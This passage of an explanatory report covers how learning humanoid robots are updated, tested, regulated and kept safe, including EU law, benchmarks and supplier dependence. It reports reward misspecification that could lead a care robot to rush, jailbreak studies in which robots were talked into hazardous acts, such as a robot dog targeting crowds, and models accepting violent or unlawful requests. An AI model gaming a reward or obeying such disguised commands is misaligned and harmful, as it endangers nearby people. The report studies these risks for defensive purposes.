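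Rao also lists "iterative self-improvement on hardware" among Argon's uses, meaning that a real robot's attempts are used to improve later ones. Argon can help by estimating from recordings how far a robot has got through a task. In RECAP, people decide which attempts succeeded. If a model decided this instead, developers could train on far more attempts, but people might not notice if it rewarded the wrong thing.

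The practice with the bin produces a plan that a robot could save as a skill and reuse, and it need not change Argon's network. A tester who only checked that the network matched the approved version would find no difference, even though the robot had gained a new skill. Any rule about updates therefore has to cover saved skills and instructions as well as the network.

### How learning changes behaviour that nobody meant to change

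Developers want robots to keep learning after deployment because real conditions differ from those in the training data. But learning also creates new conditions. A care robot that has learned to walk faster may reach residents while they are still getting out of their chairs. This rarely happened before, so its older recordings contain few examples of how to behave.

A network can also lose skills, which researchers call forgetting. It stores all its skills in the same set of numbers, its weights, so training it on one task can change how it performs another. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which sets the robots' grip force in newtons. Cups need a force of 4, and early training on cups has set w to that value. The robots then spend a month carrying heavy jugs, which need 8, and retraining on that month's data moves w to 8. The robots now crush cups, although nobody chose to change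 how they handle cups. Unintended changes like this make it hard to say who is responsible for what a robot does.

A real network has billions of weights and can learn to handle both objects, as long as the training data still include cups. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore mixed old data with new, and during deployment they froze the part of the network that interprets images and language. These measures make forgetting less likely, but developers still have to test a particular skill to know whether it has survived, and they will test only the skills they think of.

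The reward may also be a poor stand-in for what people want. RECAP's reward combines success with speed, which suits a box factory. Suppose a care robot learns from the same kind of reward, with a penalty of 2,000 for a failure. It can serve a meal gently in 300 steps and fail 1% of the time, or quickly in 200 steps and fail 4% of the time. The expected returns are

gently: −300 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −320
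quickly: −200 − 0.04 × 2,000 = −280.

A robot that maximised this reward would serve quickly and fail four times as often. With a penalty of 5,000, the return would be −350 for serving gently and −400 for serving quickly, so it would serve gently. But even a larger penalty would not prevent harms that the labels leave out. If the people judging the attempts check only whether the tray arrived, the robot gets no penalty for startling residents on the way.

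The definition of success can quickly change a robot's behaviour. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar faced up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A badly chosen definition could presumably change a robot's behaviour just as quickly.

Human corrections have a similar weakness. RECAP treats them all as good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts do not correct robots consistently. In a care home, robots would learn to rush if a tired carer kept correcting them to work faster.

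### How much testing is enough

Frequent mistakes are easy to measure. A care robot that is 99% reliable makes about 100 errors a day. If these are independent, the daily count will usually be between 80 and 120, so one day of testing is enough to show that the error rate is close to 1%. But the care company also needs to know how often a robot drops a resident, which may not happen even once in months of testing.

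If serious failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that robots failing at rate λ would have no more than a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ 3 / λ (approximately).

Showing that serious failures occur less than once per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without a serious failure. The company's 200 robots, each working 20 hours a day, log 4,000 hours a day and would need 750 days to reach that total. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or more than three years.

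If the supplier updates the policy every month and each update restarts the count, no version gets more than 30 × 4,000 = 120,000 hours. Even if the robots are much safer, a month of testing can support only a bound of one failure per 40,000 hours, or one every ten days for this fleet.

| Robots sharing a version | Time before it changes | Failure-free hours | Best bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
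| 200 | 750 days | 3,000,000 | one failure per 1,000,000 hours |
| 200 | one month | 120,000 | one per 40,000 hours |
| 1, learning individually | one month | 600 | one per 200 hours |

Individual learning is the hardest to test because every robot becomes a separate version. With fleet learning, each version accumulates far more hours of operation, but a faulty update reaches every robot. In the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues, even 60 hours without a failure would have supported only the claim that failures occur less than once every 20 hours on average, and the policy was changing throughout.

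The formula also assumes that someone notices every serious failure and that conditions during the test match those in later use. A bound calculated from tests in a quiet summer may not hold during a winter flu outbreak, when residents are weaker and more staff are off sick.

### When earlier evidence still counts

Restarting the count after every update is the most cautious rule, but it discards useful evidence when little has changed. The case for keeping evidence is strongest for parts that the update doesn't change. For example, if a separate controller limits the robots' speed and force near people, and its software stays the same, its record is still relevant after the policy changes, provided the new policy doesn't put the controller in situations that the record doesn't cover.

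A tester can compare two versions of a policy by running both on the same recorded images and instructions. Where they choose the same action, the old record still applies. Where they choose different actions, the recording cannot show what would have happened next, so the comparison shows where behaviour has changed but not whether it has improved.

This could still save a lot of testing. Suppose the two versions differ only in situations that take up 1% of working time. To show that these situations add less than one serious failure per million working hours, the tester must show that they produce less than one per 10,000 hours spent in them. That takes 30,000 failure-free hours in those situations, about a week for the whole fleet if it did nothing else. Finding every such situation is difficult, because retraining can slightly alter a network's output almost everywhere. Someone also has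 to decide how large a difference must be to matter.

A supplier could instead count each hour on earlier versions as a fraction of an hour. After a year of monthly updates without a serious failure, the fleet has 1,320,000 hours on earlier versions and 120,000 on the current one. If each old hour counts as half, the total is 780,000, which supports an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 260,000 hours. Choosing a half is a judgement, and the supplier can defend it only with a record of how often past updates made the robots worse. If an update changes how robots lift residents, old hours of lifting should probably not count.

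### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Unusually, it explicitly covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer has to assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way.

The machine's control system must keep it from acting outside its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could create a hazard. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions covering five years after each upload, and one year of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems. Authorities can request these records to check that the machine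 complies.

The rule about a defined task fits a robot that assembles boxes. It is much harder to apply to a humanoid, whose main appeal to buyers is that its tasks are not fixed in advance. A manufacturer could define the task as "helping in a care home", but a definition that broad would exclude very little.

The strictest procedure, mandatory assessment by an outside body, covers a narrower group of products. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, it applies to safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and to such systems when they are built into a machine. A learned system that detects people and stops the robot would need this assessment, but a learned policy for carrying trays, used alongside a conventional safety controller, probably would not.

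The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing services, argues that the term also covers models that learned before sale and no longer change, because they are just as unpredictable. Under this interpretation, a manufacturer that froze its model before sale would still face the stricter rules. The interpretation is not official, and the ordinary meaning of "evolving" counts against it.

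Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine is a "substantial modification" only if, among other things, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A monthly update that the supplier planned from the start therefore falls outside the definition, even if it makes a robot more dangerous. The supplier's original risk assessment should have covered that danger, so protection depends heavily on a document written before the robot learned anything at work.

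The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements, and Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that its overlap with the Machinery Regulation was confusing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force in July 2026, removed most of the overlap by taking machinery out of the part of the Act whose high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

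Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo" and argues that technical standards cannot replace legal protection in the meantime. The criticism is fair about monitoring and incident reports, which matter most for robots that change after sale. But the limits on self-evolving behaviour will apply from January 2027, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other products, such as medical devices, have also been postponed to August 2028.

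The new requirements may not apply to the model that chooses how a care robot carries coffee. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI system is still high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment or a safety component of one. A part counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks or if its failure endangers people. The robot's model could meet the second test, but it may still fall outside this high-risk category if the robot needs no outside assessment.

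Neither law covers all of these robots. The Machinery Regulation leaves out machines built for temporary use in research laboratories and most road vehicles, including driverless taxis.

### Freezing, staging and undoing updates

The care company could avoid the testing problem by refusing all updates. Evidence about a frozen policy would build up from month to month, and staff would learn what to expect. But the old evidence would become less relevant as new residents, furniture and crockery arrived in the homes, and known faults would remain unfixed.

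Refusing an update can cause harm. Suppose the current version has one serious failure per 100,000 hours and a new version would halve that rate. Over 750 days, the fleet would have about 30 serious failures with the old version and 15 with the new one. Yet the new version would almost certainly fail a test that required fewer than one serious failure per million hours. A more sensible test is whether an update is safer than the version it replaces.

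In a staged release, the supplier first sends the update to a few robots. This limits the damage but also the evidence. If, unknown to the supplier, the update causes one serious failure per 10,000 hours, ten times the current rate, the whole fleet would have about 12 serious failures in a month. Ten robots would work only 6,000 hours in that month and have 0.6 serious failures on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, so the bad update would pass more than half the time. With fifty robots, the chance of at least one would rise to 95%, but the test itself would cause about three serious failures on average.

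The supplier can get an earlier warning from minor events, such as spilled drinks, hard contacts and times a carer had to step in, because these are common enough to compare within days. They do not always rise and fall with serious failures, though, and the supplier has to decide in advance which of them should halt a release. A rule that cancelled any update after a drop in speed would have ended Physical Intelligence's box training one round before it doubled the output. In a care home, a sudden rise in hard contacts should be enough for the supplier to return to the previous version.

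Rollback, or restoring the previous version of the software, works only if the supplier has kept a working copy and the robots can still run it. Rollback should also remove any skills the new version has saved. The supplier then has to decide what to do with the recordings the faulty version made. They may contain useful examples of failure, but if people labelled the attempts wrongly, training on them again could bring the fault back in the next update.

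## Keeping robot behaviour in line with human values

To judge whether an update has made its robots better or worse, a supplier needs some idea of what they ought to do. The buyer's wishes mostly determine this in a box factory, but in a care home several people are entitled to a say in how a robot behaves, and they may disagree.

### Three meanings of alignment

A robot can follow an instruction, serve the intention behind it, or respect the other people its action affects. If a carer says "clear the table" and the robot throws away a resident's reading glasses along with the napkins, it has followed the instruction but missed the intention. If it leaves the glasses but takes the plate of a resident who is still eating, it may serve the carer's intention but still wrong the resident.

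These three meanings conflict more seriously when people want different things. Suppose a resident who has fallen twice this year asks a robot for her walking frame so that she can go into the garden alone. Her son has told the robots to keep the frame out of her reach. The owner of the homes has told them to finish the lunch round before doing anything else.

Following instructions doesn't resolve the conflict, because the robot can obey only one of the three people. Their intentions are easier to reconcile. The resident wants fresh air and some independence, the son wants her not to break a hip, and the owner wants lunch served on time. If the robot brought the frame and walked beside her, the son would probably be satisfied and she would get most of what she wanted, though not her time alone. But other residents would wait longer for their meals.

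The third meaning draws attention to people who are not giving the orders. If the robot obeys the son, the action affects his mother, who may be unable to leave her chair without the frame. Her wish should usually win if she understands the risk, because any injury would be to her hip and the decision affects how she spends her afternoon. Her son can advise her, but he should not control her movements unless the law gives him that authority. The owner can decide how to allocate the robots' time, provided the home meets its duty to look after her.

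The answer may change if dementia prevents her from understanding the risk, and a robot is poorly suited to judge that. Staff should settle the matter with her and her family beforehand and record it in her care plan. If the robot is still unsure, it should ask a carer, in line with the off-switch game.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", do not settle the disagreement between the son and the resident. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or allow harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey humans unless that conflicts with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The first law supports the son if the harm is a fall, but it supports the resident if the harm is confinement to a chair. The second law does not rank the people whom the robot must obey.

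For decades, the laws also faced a practical objection. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes the complaint of roboticists in 2009 that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Developers can now give a language model the laws as text, which removes the programming problem but does not resolve the disagreement between the resident, her son and the owner.

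### Why developers use several layers

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident. The safeguards are semantic, physical and operational. Semantic safeguards rely on understanding what objects and situations mean, and physical ones limit how the robot moves. In a care home, operational safeguards would include staff training and rules about who may give the robots orders.

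Safety layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one dangerous situation in 20, and their failures are independent, only one in 400 gets past both. But if half of each layer's misses come from the same dirty camera, about one in 40 gets past both, so adding the second layer only roughly halves the number missed.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Engineers can build a physical layer around a control barrier function. This is a quantity, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. To keep a robot at least 0.5 metres from a stationary person, they can use h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the person in metres. The control barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

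dh/dt ≥ −a × h,

where a is a constant that the engineers choose. If the robot moves straight towards the person at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so the condition becomes

v ≤ a(d − 0.5).

With a = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.6 metres away. It must stop at 0.5 metres. If it starts 2 metres away and always moves as fast as the condition allows, it will be about 1.05 metres away after one second and 0.57 metres away after three, and it will keep slowing down without ever coming closer than 0.5 metres.

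The condition acts as a filter between the policy and the motors. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.2 metres per second when the robot is one metre from the person, the filter reduces it to 0.5. The guarantee applies to any policy, so it still applies after the policy is updated. But it holds only if the person stands still, the robot has the correct distance, and its motors can slow it as quickly as the filter requires.

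Now suppose the person walks towards the robot at one metre per second. When they are 0.6 metres apart and the robot is moving forward at its permitted 0.1 metres per second, the gap closes at 1.1 metres per second and the person is inside the limit in about 0.09 seconds. Stopping the robot instantly would delay this by about a hundredth of a second.

Engineers can allow for the person's speed, w, by changing the condition to v ≤ a(d − 0.5) − w. With w = 1, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second from 2 metres away and must stop at 1.5 metres. If the person comes closer than that, it must back away, possibly into someone behind it. If people approach from both sides of a narrow corridor, there may be no speed that satisfies the condition.

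A perception error also breaks the guarantee. If the cameras overestimate the distance by 0.3 metres, then at a true distance of 0.6 metres the filter allows 0.4 metres per second, four times the intended speed. The robot stops only 0.2 metres from the person. If the overestimate is more than half a metre, the robot touches the person. A wider safety margin would help, but a robot that always stayed a metre away could not hand a cup to someone.

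If the cameras miss the person, the filter has no distance to calculate with. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which the person detectors of social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A mathematically sound safeguard could therefore protect some visitors to a care home less well than others.

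Google says that Gemini Robotics ER 2, its reasoning model that can direct Spot, also halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets work resume once the area is clear. This is a useful extra check, but Google DeepMind warned that a similar feature in an earlier model was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot in the home would still need a separate controller that could stop it when the model failed to detect someone.

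A minimum distance is no use when a robot has to lift a resident, which requires limits on force instead. It also doesn't account for whether a cup holds cold or boiling water. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

### Written rules for robots

Semantic safety means avoiding harms that can be recognised only by understanding the situation. Sermanet and colleagues give examples such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. No one could list every such case, so the researchers wrote general rules in ordinary language and gave them to the model with each request. They call a set of these rules a constitution.

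Most of the constitutions, or lists of rules for robots, were generated by software. The process began with photographs of homes and offices, taken by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. An AI model proposed a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it to the photograph. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the edited scene, and a rule against the bad ones. For an image with a chainsaw added to a tabletop, the rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Software then combined thousands of these rules into shorter lists for people to review.

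The model can then check an instruction against the list of rules. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, flagged this as breaking a rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some came from the altered photographs, some from reports of injuries at about 100 American hospitals, and others from ethical dilemmas and science fiction. The collection has almost 3 million instructions, but the evaluation set has only 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of those. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that match people's.

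They compared 339 constitutions, each in two conditions. In one, the model used its normal judgement. In the other, they reversed its sense of good and bad but told it to stick to any constitution it had, to see how much protection the rules alone could give.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal judgement | Reversed judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
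| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's score of 84.3% averages two conditions, one in which the model had normal judgement and one in which its judgement was bad. With normal judgement, the best constitution raised the score only from 83.6% to 87.7%, and even this comparison slightly favours the constitution, because the model without rules was given a vaguer question. Rules made a much larger difference when the model's judgement was bad. A rule against leaving a fenced area, for example, can work without relying on the model's judgement of what is good.

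The best constitution is about as long as a short novel, which makes it slow to use and hard for a care home's staff to check. The 32-rule version scored only two percentage points lower. Much of the extra length came from amendments. A model generated a situation in which a rule would lead to the wrong action, such as Asimov's first law preventing life-saving surgery, and then added an exception. Five rounds of this raised the score of another set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

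Short rules sometimes did better. On the questions about injuries, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.7% with six generated rules, 89.7% with no rules and 87.6% with Asimov's laws.

Rules that score well may still not resolve a conflict between people. Under one of the generated constitutions, a robot must put people's safety and well-being first, follow instructions carefully and get consent before acting. In the case of the walking frame, the first rule favours the son, the second favours whoever spoke last, and the third favours the resident. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that rules may conflict, and because laws and customs differ, they do not recommend one constitution for everyone. The care company would have to write its own priorities into the rules, including whose consent counts.

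The model also has to interpret the rules sensibly. During a live demonstration, it flagged cutting a banana as a problem because of a rule about fragile items, and cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The first result is silly, but some people would agree with the second.

### Tests with videos, robot bodies and tools

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the next version of the benchmark, which came closer to what a robot has to do. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. The scenarios and videos are based on real injury reports, and an AI model generated the videos. Five people labelled each scenario and video.

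GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest models tested, identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at predicting the effects of an action. The top score was 74% for judging whether an action would make an injury more or less likely, and 66% for predicting how severe an injury would be after the action. The models were also less accurate at recognising risks on video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and a smaller amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

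Each model also had to name the last moment in each video at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about a metre in 0.75 seconds, so a robot relying on this estimate might act slightly too late.

The models did worst when they had to consider the robot's own body. In one task, a robot can carry up to 10 kilograms per arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and cannot lift more than that. The model sees a picture and is asked to point to the objects the robot can safely lift, and pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation. On tasks like this, the models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases and had particular trouble with the shape and type of the gripper.

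These results date from September 2025, and newer models have improved. According to Google, Gemini Robotics ER 2 improved significantly in July 2026 on tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and outperformed other leading models. At the same time, the company introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for agents. Parada explains that it tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the tools that move the robot, predicts when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when unsure. The ER 2 model card refers readers to a separate technical report for the scores (Google DeepMind, 2026).

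The right behaviour in the walking-frame case is to ask for help, but asking takes up a supervisor's time. A good score therefore has to reward a model for asking when it should and for carrying on otherwise.

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released the benchmark ASIMOV-Jailbreak alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new vision-language-action model. A jailbreak is an instruction that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the benchmark tests resistance to unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, and that Google DeepMind does not present it as a broad measure of robot safety.

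*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the new model as safer and more reliable, but one of the release's best-known figures, 99.5% for jailbreak resistance, is for Gemini 4 Argon, which helped develop Gemini Robotics 2.5 through simulation. The comparison figure for Gemini Robotics ER 2 was 82%. EconoTimes reports that Google DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak.

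In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the hands and arms of an Apollo 2 humanoid, which picked and packed parts with a 96% success rate. That rate measures whether the robot did its job, but does not show whether any of the failures were harmful.

If the jailbreak figures are comparable, the share of attacks that succeed fell from 18% to 0.5%, which is a large improvement. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who finds an instruction that works can use it again.

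### Discrimination and harmful orders

A robot may also treat people badly when nobody is trying to misuse it. Azeem and colleagues tested several highly rated language models on decisions a robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone, whom to rescue and how to help at home. They varied the descriptions of the people by race, gender, disability, nationality, religion and combinations of these.

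The models gave discriminatory answers. For example, they labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". In a care home, a robot with this bias might keep away from a resident who cannot speak, or give less weight to her signals that something is wrong. She could not complain aloud, and staff might not notice the pattern unless they compared how the robot treated different residents.

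Azeem and colleagues also gave the models requests in unrestricted language, including dangerous and unlawful ones. Every model accepted some requests that would have led to violence, sexual predation or the removal of a disabled person's mobility aid. The last is similar to the son's instruction about the walking frame. He means well, but an abuser could give the same order in the same words, so a robot cannot judge it from the words alone.

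The models in that study are now more than two years old, but Barez describes more recent experiments in his June 2026 article. He and colleagues in the United States tested whether the safeguards that stop models from producing harmful text still work when the model controls a robot. The robots easily rejected openly malicious commands. Yet the researchers got a range of robots to do hazardous things through written instructions alone, without exploiting any flaw in the software or hardware. For instance, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as targets for an attack.

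A verbal refusal is weak evidence about what a robot will do. A model may have learned to reject requests that sound harmful, but whether a robot causes harm depends on how its movements affect the people around it. A harmful plan can consist entirely of movements that would be harmless elsewhere.

One possible defence is a second model that checks the first model's commands. Sermanet and colleagues tested this in seven driving situations, such as a collision with a pedestrian, assuming that an attacker had already compromised the main model. Several versions of the checker, including one with no constitution but with step-by-step reasoning and a warning about manipulation, caught all seven harmful commands, while the simplest version caught five.

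Catching all seven commands is encouraging but not conclusive, since a checker that caught only 65% of such commands would still have about a 5% chance of catching all seven. The checker also needs trustworthy information. In the driving cases, it could see the road, but if someone tells a care robot that a sealed bottle contains a resident's medicine, neither model can tell from a camera that it contains something else.

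Barez recommends safeguards that do not depend on the model being right, such as an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The brake is sensible for any robot that can stop safely. The zones are harder to apply, because the robot has to detect where people are, often with another neural network, and a care robot has to enter the zones to help someone out of a chair. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the universities behind the study by Azeem and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that language models should not be the only systems controlling a robot, especially in care, homes and factories.

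### Whether stronger models are safer

Developers reasonably argue that more capable models will behave more safely. For example, such a model can infer from a person's tremor that the robot should not fill their cup to the brim. Jindal and colleagues found that larger models generally recognised dangers better than smaller ones, and that giving models more time to reason reduced violations of a robot's physical limits.

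They also trained a Google robotics model to list every object in the picture, then decide whether each meets the limits, then answer. After training on only 200 examples, it had a lower violation rate than any other major model tested, and its written reasoning was half as long. In one case, the robot must not touch anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a smoking rope. The original model recognised the danger but misunderstood the request and pointed to the rope. The retrained model pointed only to objects it had judged safe.

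This shows that some unsafe answers come from muddled reasoning, which training can correct. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the model may have partly learned to handle that kind of question. Jindal and colleagues also cite conflicting research on whether more reasoning makes models safer. In one of those studies, models that reasoned longer sometimes became more confident in wrong answers.

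The models that reason best are often too large to run on a robot, so a robot that loses its connection has to rely on a smaller one. GPT-5's two smaller versions were 20% and 5% less accurate than the full model at identifying the likely injury. More time to reason narrowed the gap on other tasks, but a robot holding a slippery cup has little time to reason.

A model's understanding of danger can also be misused. When Sermanet and colleagues reversed their model's judgement, its score fell from 83.6% to 33.6%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, but the model scored lower because it used its knowledge of harm to give wrong answers. The developers' argument is therefore strongest for accidents caused by ignorance or poor reasoning. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, and weaker still for the walking frame, where the robot may understand what everyone wants and still be unable to satisfy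 them all.

### From a test score to a care home

Most of these benchmarks measure what a model says about a situation, but a care company needs to know what a robot will do in one. Benchmarks also need plenty of dangerous cases, whereas most things a robot does in a care home are harmless. Suppose a safety model checks 1,000 actions per robot per day, one of which is dangerous, and judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Across 200 robots, it would miss 10 dangerous actions a day and block almost 10,000 harmless ones, so staff would soon be tempted to turn the safety model off.

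The choice of questions also matters. Jindal and colleagues removed written scenarios on which their human raters disagreed too much. That makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but it excludes many of the cases in which people's values conflict. The walking frame case would probably have been left out of the benchmark. Hospital injury reports include broken hips but not the misery of someone who is never allowed into the garden.

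Google built the ASIMOV benchmarks with its own models and also uses the benchmarks to test its models. The scores may still be right, and others can check them because Google published the questions. But Gemini's score may have dropped less on video partly because Gemini was familiar with the kind of footage that Google's video generator produces. The care company has more reason to trust a result from an outside tester who used new questions and a real robot.

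Benchmarks are still useful for finding faults before anyone gets hurt. If a model points to a 30-kilogram box when asked what it can safely lift, it is not ready to lift residents. A high score is much weaker evidence that a robot is safe, especially if the robot has kept learning since the test.

When nobody can show that a robot is safe in general, Azeem and colleagues suggest testing it for a particular setting and set of tasks. The care company could start by having robots carry covered trays along corridors, while it records near misses and compares how the robots treat different residents. It could then require separate evidence before letting them pour hot drinks, and further evidence before letting them lift anyone out of bed.

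## Dependence on a few makers, models and online services

The supplier that updates the care company's robots could also stop supplying them. The harm would depend on how much the company lost while it went without the supplier, and on how much time and money it needed to replace the supplier. The company is dependent on a supplier only if the loss would be large and replacement would be slow and expensive.

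Many things that people use every day fail this test. The homes use thousands of paper cups a week and could hardly manage without them, but another wholesaler could deliver more the next day. A robot that plays the piano in the lounge might be impossible to replace, but everyone would still get their meals if it broke.

Market share indicates how much choice a buyer has before signing a contract, while dependence concerns the choice that remains afterwards. A high market share therefore does not prove dependence. A wholesaler that sells 90% of a country's paper cups has little hold over a care home if rival wholesalers have plenty in stock. The supplier of the robots' model might have only 2% of its market and still have a strong hold over the company, because no other model is ready to run on the company's 200 robots.

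### What the care company would lose

The cost of losing a supplier is roughly

daily loss × days needed to replace the supplier + one-off cost of switching.

Suppose each idle robot costs the company £100 a day in temporary staff, provided it can still find people who know how to do the work by hand. Four robots a month break down and need a spare part. With invented but plausible replacement times, and leaving out the one-off costs, the losses would be as follows:

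| What the supplier withdraws | Robots idle | Time to replace it | Cost of lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that plans longer jobs | all 200 at once | 1 month | £600,000 |
| Model that moves the robots | all 200 at once | 6 months | £3,600,000 |
| Spare parts | none at first, 24 after six months | 6 months | about £216,000 |
| Software updates | none at first | 6 months | depends on which faults remain |
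| New robot bodies | none until robots wear out | 12 months | depends on the age of the fleet |

The model is the hardest to replace because a new one must learn to move the same body and then pass the company's safety tests. Losing updates is easy to underestimate because it has no immediate effect, but a year later the robots may still have a widely known security flaw.

The table leaves out the parts the robot's maker buys from other companies, such as motors, magnets and chips. The care company has no contract with those suppliers and may not know who they are. If one of them stops delivering, the care company will notice only that its spare parts are late.

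Even a supplier that keeps providing its service can benefit from a company's dependence. If the company's robots have three years of work left and changing their model would cost £3.6 million, the supplier could raise its annual fee by almost £1.2 million before switching became cheaper for the company.

### A market with few makers

Most humanoid robots come from China. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites a Barclays estimate that China accounted for around 85% of the world's humanoid deployments in 2025. This figure measures deployments rather than production, but estimates of sales are just as high. Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told Congress that Chinese firms had "roughly 90 percent" of global shipments, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese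 robots over security* (2026). TechRepublic reported 97% for the first half of 2026.

Two companies dominate within China. According to 2025 figures from the research firm Omdia, cited by ABC News, Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 of about 15,000 humanoids, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Unitree and AGIBOT alone contribute at least 33.3² + 33.3², or about 2,200. Under the US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

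These figures come from a young market in which most humanoids do not yet do everyday work. Losing a supplier would be a nuisance for a university that uses robots for research, but much more serious for a hospital or warehouse that had arranged its work around them.

American makers also rely on Chinese parts. In April 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Chinese export controls on rare-earth magnets had affected production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. In June 2026, the American chipmaker Nvidia revealed a reference design for a humanoid that other developers can build on. According to ABC News, it uses a body from the Chinese company Unitree.

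A few companies may also come to supply most robot models, because a developer can offer one model for many kinds of body. Google DeepMind's models already move Apptronik's Apollo 2 and direct Boston Dynamics' Spot. A buyer who switched to another make of robot might still depend on the same model supplier.

### The American ban

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that authorises radio equipment, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market by adding them to its Covered List, a register of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them. The FCC (2026) said it was legally obliged to act because a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it a formal determination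 the day before.

The ban covers much more than the humanoids and four-legged robots that news reports concentrated on. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the ban covers machines that move over the ground at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. This includes household vacuum cleaners and delivery robots. The ban exempts fixed industrial arms, drones, road vehicles covered by other rules and medical devices. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* adds that the ban may also cover warehouse vehicles that only follow set paths.

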